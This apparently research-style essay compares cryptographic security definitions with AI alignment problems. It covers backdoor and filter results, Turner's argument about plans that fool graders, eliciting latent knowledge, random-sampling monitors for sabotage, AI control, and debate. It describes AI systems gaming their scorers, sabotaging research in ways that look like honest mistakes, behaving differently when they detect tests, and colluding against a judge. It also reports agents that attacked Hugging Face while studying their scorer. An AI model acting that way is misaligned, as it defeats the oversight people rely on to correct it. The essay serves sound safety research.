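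There are also early attempts at a shared framework. Villa and colleagues restate the result about filters in their own terms, and Nayebi presents several earlier alignment proposals as special cases of agreement. But neither has anything like Canetti's composition theorem for combining results from different threat models. A company that proved its model has no detectable trigger, for example, still wouldn't know how the model responds to a malicious email.

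None of these researchers needed a general theory of agency. The backdoor game is about functions. Villa and colleagues treat an agent as a system whose results are programs to run. Ball and colleagues call agency "a complicated term to define" and prove their theorems without defining it. Nayebi comes closest to needing such a theory, because his agents update their beliefs, but he borrows the ideal reasoner that economists use. His agents' objectives are given at the start, so he doesn't have to work out what any system is trying to achieve.

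Several of the models do need an account of what people want. Villa and colleagues leave that account to φ, and Nayebi leaves it to the scores. Goldwasser, who coauthored the filter result, has remarked that "human values" lacks a definition she could work with. Cryptography could usually avoid this problem because users of encryption want something fairly easy to state, such as that nobody else can read their messages.

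The backdoor game avoids the problem differently, by requiring the defender to know only whether an answer differs from the original function's, not whether it is good. This is probably why its theorems are the most precise of the group. But this approach works only because the game begins with an original function that everyone trusts. A developer whose training process produces a deceptive model may never have had a cooperative one to compare it with.

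## Where AI misalignment differs from an attack on a cipher

Security games for AI systems borrow cryptography's model of an adversary attacking a scheme. A misaligned system fits this model awkwardly, because its developer made it and it may not be trying to defeat anything. The comparison is weaker still because the two cases differ in who judges success, what helps the defender, whether a proof can apply to the system, and how much time people have to correct mistakes.

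### An adversary that comes from training

A cipher has no influence on why an eavesdropper wants a message. Some threats to AI systems also come from outsiders with their own motives, such as a stranger who emails instructions to an AI assistant. Misalignment is different because the developer's training produces whatever goals the system has. If training goes well, the system may have no reason to look for weaknesses in its safeguards.

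Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that such a search results from one particular design, which developers can avoid. In this design, one part proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. The proposer's only aim is a high score. Suppose people want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. A plan that tricks the grader into a huge estimate scores higher than one that would produce a realistic number of diamonds, so the proposer looks for such plans even if the proposer's training worked exactly as intended.

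Turner compares two schoolchildren. One cares only about how his mother would rate his behaviour, and the other cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans higher if they keep him near the teacher. Eventually he discovers that some strange scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Someone could fool the second child too, but he has no reason to search for ways to fool himself.

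The best-rated plan also tends to be more overrated when the search is larger. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and each rating has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of three plans is then overrated by about 0.85 on average, and the best-rated of a million by about 4.9. Turner thinks people mostly avoid this problem because they consider a few sensible plans and don't search for the one they would rate highest.

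Turner's argument also challenges Wentworth's search for True Names. He points out that people already know what it means to pick five flowers, so a better definition of flowers wouldn't help. A system that maximizes people's evaluations of its plans would still find plans that score well but have nothing to do with flowers. He expects the same problem with petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe, and concludes that the design is at fault, not the complexity of human values.

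One critic replied that the outcome matters, whatever the system cares about. He argued that a capable system's plans are always strongly selected for something, and that instilling exactly the right goal is as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. A system with a slightly wrong goal might not manipulate any grader, but it might compete with people for resources. Turner answered that values needn't be perfect. The critic had accepted that an AI with his own current values would do about as well as one with an idealized version of them. Turner's answer is fair for flaws as small as those in the critic's values, but nobody knows whether training would produce flaws that small.

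In 2023 people debated the same question on LessWrong. The person who started it doubted that safety has to hold up against an adversary, arguing that if a system wants to break its safeguards, its developers have already made a massive mistake. A defender of the stricter standard argued that the adversary comes from the system's own planning. His example was "liemonds", imaginary objects that the system's values don't distinguish from diamonds and that are much easier to make in bulk. A system that searches for the highest-valued plan will make liemonds instead of diamonds.

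The defender's opponent objected that the system would use its planner to find ways to get diamonds, not high valuations. Similarly, a person can want to make a million dollars without wanting to be convinced that they have made it. The defender then described a man who values saving lives and decides to freeze people's heads so that computers can simulate them later. In evolutionary terms this is a bizarre exploit, since the simulated people have no genes, but the man sincerely believes he is saving lives. This seems to me the strongest example in the debate, because it needs no hostility or self-deception. The man is pursuing his own goal, which differs from the one evolution selected for.

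Another participant compared the problem to a fantasy game whose rules let players mix bread, garlic and a healing potion into a huge explosion. The players search the rules hard enough to ruin the battles the game master had planned, even though they aren't his enemies.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their automated scorer worked, not by stealing answer keys. Current methods can therefore produce systems that study whatever grades them, but this doesn't refute Turner, who argued that developers should build a different kind of system.

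Even if he is right about the finished system, training involves a search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) looks at the helper systems that developers use to train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that provides its training signal, because training rewards whatever raises that signal. It is less likely to exploit a helper that only inspects it for hidden goals, as long as training doesn't depend on what that helper finds.

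The cryptographers' worst-case standard therefore suits anything that grades, filters or monitors an AI system under optimization pressure, but it may be much too strict for the system's own values. Someone in the 2023 debate suggested a weaker standard, which assumes that nobody is trying to minimize the real goal and requires that selecting strongly for a proxy still produce a corresponding amount of it. But the same person noted that if a hospital scores nurses on their paperwork, the paperwork takes time away from patients, so maximizing the proxy can hurt patients almost as much as an enemy would. The weaker standard may turn into the strict one when the proxy and the goal compete for the same resource.

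### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

In the two-message game, the adversary wins by naming the right message. Cryptographers agree on this condition, and whoever runs the game can always tell who won because they tossed the coin. The condition "the system acts against human interests" is much harder to apply. People's interests conflict, as the young smoker's and his insurer's do. Whoever judges the system is also part of the world it acts on, and may have to rely on reports that the system wrote.

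The participants in the 2023 debate ran into this problem when they discussed how robust a safety property must be without having one to examine. One asked for an example of a safety property that might not need to withstand an adversary, and the person who had started the debate replied that the confusion was about where the pressure would come from. Another asked what an approximately good proxy for corrigibility would look like.

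A supporter of the precedent could reply that "learns something about the message" seems an obvious definition of a break only in hindsight. Katz and Lindell's students still get the definition wrong, and nobody had a workable version for public-key encryption before 1982. Cryptographers also didn't have to agree about which harms matter, because they could, for example, count every forged signature as a break. AI developers could be just as strict and treat all unapproved payments and all connections to unlisted computers as failures, which a program can check.

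Strict rules block more legitimate uses in AI than in cryptography. Honest people never need to forge a signature, so a definition of security that forbids all forgeries doesn't restrict them. But an AI assistant that may never pay anyone can't book a train ticket. If it asks for approval each time, its user has to judge each payment, and the rule was meant to replace that human judgment.

Researchers have also looked for conditions that are narrower than "human interests" but still concern misalignment. One comes from eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a system to report what it knows. Suppose the system guards a diamond, and a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that everything looks normal. The training has failed if the system knows the diamond is gone but says it is still there. Researchers work on ELK by having a "builder" propose a training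 method and a "breaker" describe a case where it would fail.

The builder-breaker game in Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) resembles the play about Kerberos, but the breaker can use any scenario that the builder can't rule out, not only attacks that someone could carry out today. ELK's condition is short and most people would accept it, but it depends on the word "knows", which nobody has satisfactorily defined. I think the precedent from cryptography supports looking for conditions this short, but it gives little reason to expect a usable definition of human interests.

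### What could replace the secret key

A receiver can keep secrets from a much cleverer eavesdropper because she knows the secret key, and without it the eavesdropper faces an infeasible computation. People who oversee an AI system more capable than themselves would need a similar advantage.

In *Call for suggestions*, a discussion of an AI safety course he was planning, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak remarks that the question of how a weak agent can verify a strong one is closely related to his own field, complexity theory. Researchers there study interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a weak verifier.

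A simple check on multiplication shows how a weak overseer can catch a powerful system's error. Suppose the system claims that 123 × 457 = 56,221. The overseer picks a random prime number, say 7, and compares remainders. Dividing 123 by 7 leaves 4, and dividing 457 by 7 leaves 2. The product of these remainders is 8, which leaves 1 when divided by 7. The claimed answer leaves 4, so it must be wrong. The correct answer is 56,211, so the claim is off by 10, and the check would miss this only if the overseer had picked 2 or 5. The other eight primes below 30 all expose the error. For very long numbers, she can use a longer list of primes to make the chance of missing an error tiny, with far less work than long multiplication.

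The overseer's secret is the prime she picks. A system that knew she would pick 7 could pass the check with an answer that was wrong by a multiple of 7, much as the dishonest prover in the attack on Fiat–Shamir worked out the challenge in advance. Unpredictable randomness can therefore replace the secret key. This check doesn't need a hard problem, because no system, however intelligent, can predict a fair random choice.

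Random checks can also help with monitoring. Suppose an overseer inspects a random tenth of a system's actions and recognizes any sabotage among them. If the system needs fifty acts of sabotage to reach its goal, she will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 percent. If a single act is enough, she will miss it 90 percent of the time.

A researcher from Redwood Research similarly distinguishes, in the discussion of Barak's course, between concentrated failures and spread-out ones, such as an AI system quietly sabotaging research. The researcher calls spread-out failures very important and says that good material on them is lacking. The calculation makes these failures look easy to handle only because it assumes that the overseer recognizes sabotage, but a deliberately weak experiment can look like an honest mistake.

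Most plans, unlike multiplication problems, have no right answer. Turner denies the common hope that judging a plan is easier than producing one, at least when a system knows how its judge works and designs plans to fool her. He was about 95 percent confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against a system of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are guesses, but they fit the difference between the two cases. An interactive proof remains sound even if the prover knows everything except the verifier's random choices, but random choices can't hide a human judge's biases.

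Debate is a proposal to help the judge by having two AI systems criticize each other in front of her. She may still be too biased or understand too little to pick the right side, and the two systems may collude.

AI developers have some advantages that cryptographers lack. They can read the system's internal numbers, copy it, retrain it, and restart it from an earlier point to see what it does differently. Cryptographers' proofs can restart an imaginary adversary this way, but nobody can restart a real eavesdropper. Developers may even control how hard the system searches. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mentions iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme that repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person helped by copies of the previous model. In the best case, developers using it could steer the optimization away from inputs that might fool a helper.

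These advantages shrink if the system can recognize a test. Barak wanted his course to cover why models might be able to tell training, evaluation and deployment apart and act differently in each. A developer who restarts such a model a thousand times in a test may not learn how it will behave in deployment.

Some security researchers suggest running AI systems on formally verified software, which is software proved to meet its specification. The proof holds no matter how intelligent the AI is. But it covers only that software, not the people who will read what the AI writes and act on it.

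When a claim has a definite answer, an overseer can have an advantage that doesn't shrink as AI systems improve, but nobody has found a comparable advantage for judging whether a plan is good.

### Proofs about trained networks

Cryptographers design their schemes to make proofs possible, as Cramer and Shoup did when they added a tag to ElGamal encryption. Training produces a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well. Nothing in that process favours networks that people can prove things about.

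In 2022, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside used this difference to argue against the search for airtight guarantees. They wrote that people in information security and the military face adversaries every day and try to improve security step by step rather than rule out every failure. They added that even RSA might turn out to be breakable. A reader answered that cryptography had produced valuable innovations by aiming at rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions.

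The reply conceded the point about cryptography but argued that information security involves much more than encryption, since a proof about an algorithm doesn't show anyone how to keep the private key private. It added that theory has achieved less for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, than for cryptography. The reader accepted both points but still wanted to know how much worse computer security would be without its theorists.

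The first of these points describes the history of encryption well, but it doesn't count against proofs. Attackers went around the proved parts of TLS and SSH, but engineers still needed those parts to be sound. The second point is more serious for AI. *A perspective on AI safety* argues, as the cryptographers do, against trusting defences that look convincing until an attacker adapts to them. It recommends looking for algorithms with explicit guarantees, using interpretability, machine learning theory and SMT solvers (programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once), though it says these tools are hard to scale up to modern models.

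Barak knows the precedent well, having taught cryptography and co-written a textbook on computational complexity. But when a reader suggested that his course cover agent foundations, including how an agent can trust another whose reasoning it can't predict, he answered that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". The reader replied that every rigorous empirical science has some theory, and that Barak surely hadn't taught cryptography purely empirically, although it too deals with adversaries. I think that's fair, but it doesn't settle which theory to teach, because agent foundations doesn't yet have many theorems about AI systems that people use, as cryptography does about the schemes that people use.

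Someone else in the same discussion proposed teaching barriers, which are proofs that an entire family of techniques can't solve a problem. Theorists have proved several for the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Another participant explained that theorists therefore rarely attack the question directly and work on related problems instead. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters is a barrier for AI safety. Barriers don't make any system safe, but they can keep people from relying on a method that can't work, and proving them doesn't require understanding a particular trained network.

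Proofs might also cover trained networks if researchers put the network in the adversary's place and let the scheme be the rules for handling its output. A typical reduction runs the adversary without looking inside it, so only the scheme has to be simple enough to analyse, even if the adversary is very complicated. Redwood's work on AI control goes in this direction by seeking safeguards that hold even when the model is trying to subvert them. Randomized smoothing is similar because its certificate holds for any image classifier, however incomprehensible.

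Under this approach, a proof might show that a model can't send data out of a building without a person's approval, but not that the model's goals match its developers' goals. The scheme also has to let useful output through. An encryption scheme can give an eavesdropper only random-looking numbers, whereas people use an AI system because its output affects what they do.

### Thirty-six years of corrections

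Between the first definition of semantic security in 1982 and TLS 1.3 in 2018, cryptographers repeatedly discovered that they had overlooked something. These oversights let attackers expose passwords and forge signatures, but the damage was recoverable, and the people maintaining the systems replaced the weak parts. Researchers published most of the attacks, so everyone could learn from them.

Some people doubt that AI developers will get as many chances as cryptographers have had. A participant in the discussion of Barak's course cites the view that people will have only one attempt at making a fully superhuman system safe, and derives another barrier from it, which is that a method can't work if it depends on first observing how such a system behaves. This follows only if the first failure is irreversible. Researchers can still use the failures of weaker systems to correct their definitions,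 as long as stronger systems fail in similar ways.

Time may be short even without an irreversible failure. According to David Manheim, who helped classify the variants of Goodhart's law, Yudkowsky himself came to think that too little time remains for agent foundations to have a significant effect. Manheim called this conclusion premature in 2023 and gave several reasons:

- Much practical safety research investigates problems that theorists had identified years earlier, and theoretical arguments have influenced policy.
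- Nobody knows how much time there is, and governments may slow development down.
- Methods that control systems of roughly human ability may give people another decade or two, but may then fail for much more capable ones.
- Practical safety research was no longer short of money, and people who are good at the mathematics are not always suited to experiments.

He also argued that short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed. That is true, but they hurt some approaches more than others, since a better monitor helps as soon as it is running, while half a theory of agency may not help at all. His first reason is stronger because it explains how unfinished theory can be useful. The remark about money describes 2023 and may not stay true. One of his readers worried that ideas about how agents plan can also help people build more capable agents, and had kept several such ideas private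 for more than a year.

Hendrycks and Woodside warn that some kinds of reasoning about what would succeed in the limit lead researchers to exclude valuable work. Cryptographers found a practical compromise in concrete security, which gives figures for a particular key and amount of computation. A guarantee for AI systems of limited ability could be similarly useful, though its users would have to know when to stop relying on it.

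### Whether AI can speed up definitions as well as proofs

By 2026, AI systems could prove new theorems in research mathematics. If they can do decades of theoretical work in a few years, short timelines are a weaker objection to a mathematical approach.

The history of encryption suggests that faster proofs would have removed only part of the delay. Rackoff and Simon described the strongest chosen-ciphertext attack in 1991, so cryptographers had the definition they needed for 27 of the 36 years between 1982 and 2018. Faster proofs might have shortened the first nine years and made practical schemes available sooner, but they wouldn't have persuaded anyone to stop supporting old browsers. An AI developer can replace its own model more easily than the whole internet can replace a protocol, so the delay in replacing old systems may be shorter for AI.

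A computer checking every step would have caught the misused lemma in the proof for OCB2, but it would have accepted the proof for SSH, where only the model of the server was wrong.

Proofs are well suited to automation because a program can check them, but there is no such test for a definition. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes a project to measure and improve how well language models do "conceptual reasoning", roughly reasoning about questions for which nobody has access to the right answer. Its standard example is philosophy, and choosing a definition of corrigibility also belongs in this category. The project assumes, but has not yet shown, that such reasoning can be improved separately and that the improvement would help safety more than it would help AI research in general.

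Still, cryptographers have ways of testing a definition, and AI systems could speed up several of them. One is to look for a scheme that meets the definition but is obviously insecure, such as an encryption scheme that hides its key but reveals the message. Another is to prove that two definitions are equivalent, or find a scheme that meets only one of them. Rackoff's counterexample to the 1995 definition of key exchange was a small protocol that a machine might have found in an afternoon. In each case a person can examine the result and decide whether it matters. But these searches would not have revealed that SSH servers wait for the rest of a packet unless someone had first told the machine to look at a real server.

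Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects some people's hope of leaving the whole problem to an AI scientist. He expects no clear gap between the arrival of AI systems that can do expert research on their own and the wide use of powerful AI agents, so the AI scientist would have no time to work before those agents were in wide use. He also doubts that one brilliant idea would solve the problem, and expects safety to require many imperfect layers of defence before and after deployment. Cryptography partly supports him. It did have a brilliant idea in semantic security, but web encryption still needed decades of additions and repairs.

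Relying on AI systems for definitions also brings back the problem of the grader. Someone in the 2023 debate imagined a genie that writes a 30,000-word book, optimized to convince you that it contains the solution to alignment, and asked whether you would expect the solution to be in it. If the book contained a formal proof, a simple program could check it, however persuasive the prose was. But people would still have to judge whether the theorem was about the right thing, and the genie would know what they find convincing. They could ask other AI systems to look for cases where the definition fails, since a concrete counterexample is much easier to judge than a book.
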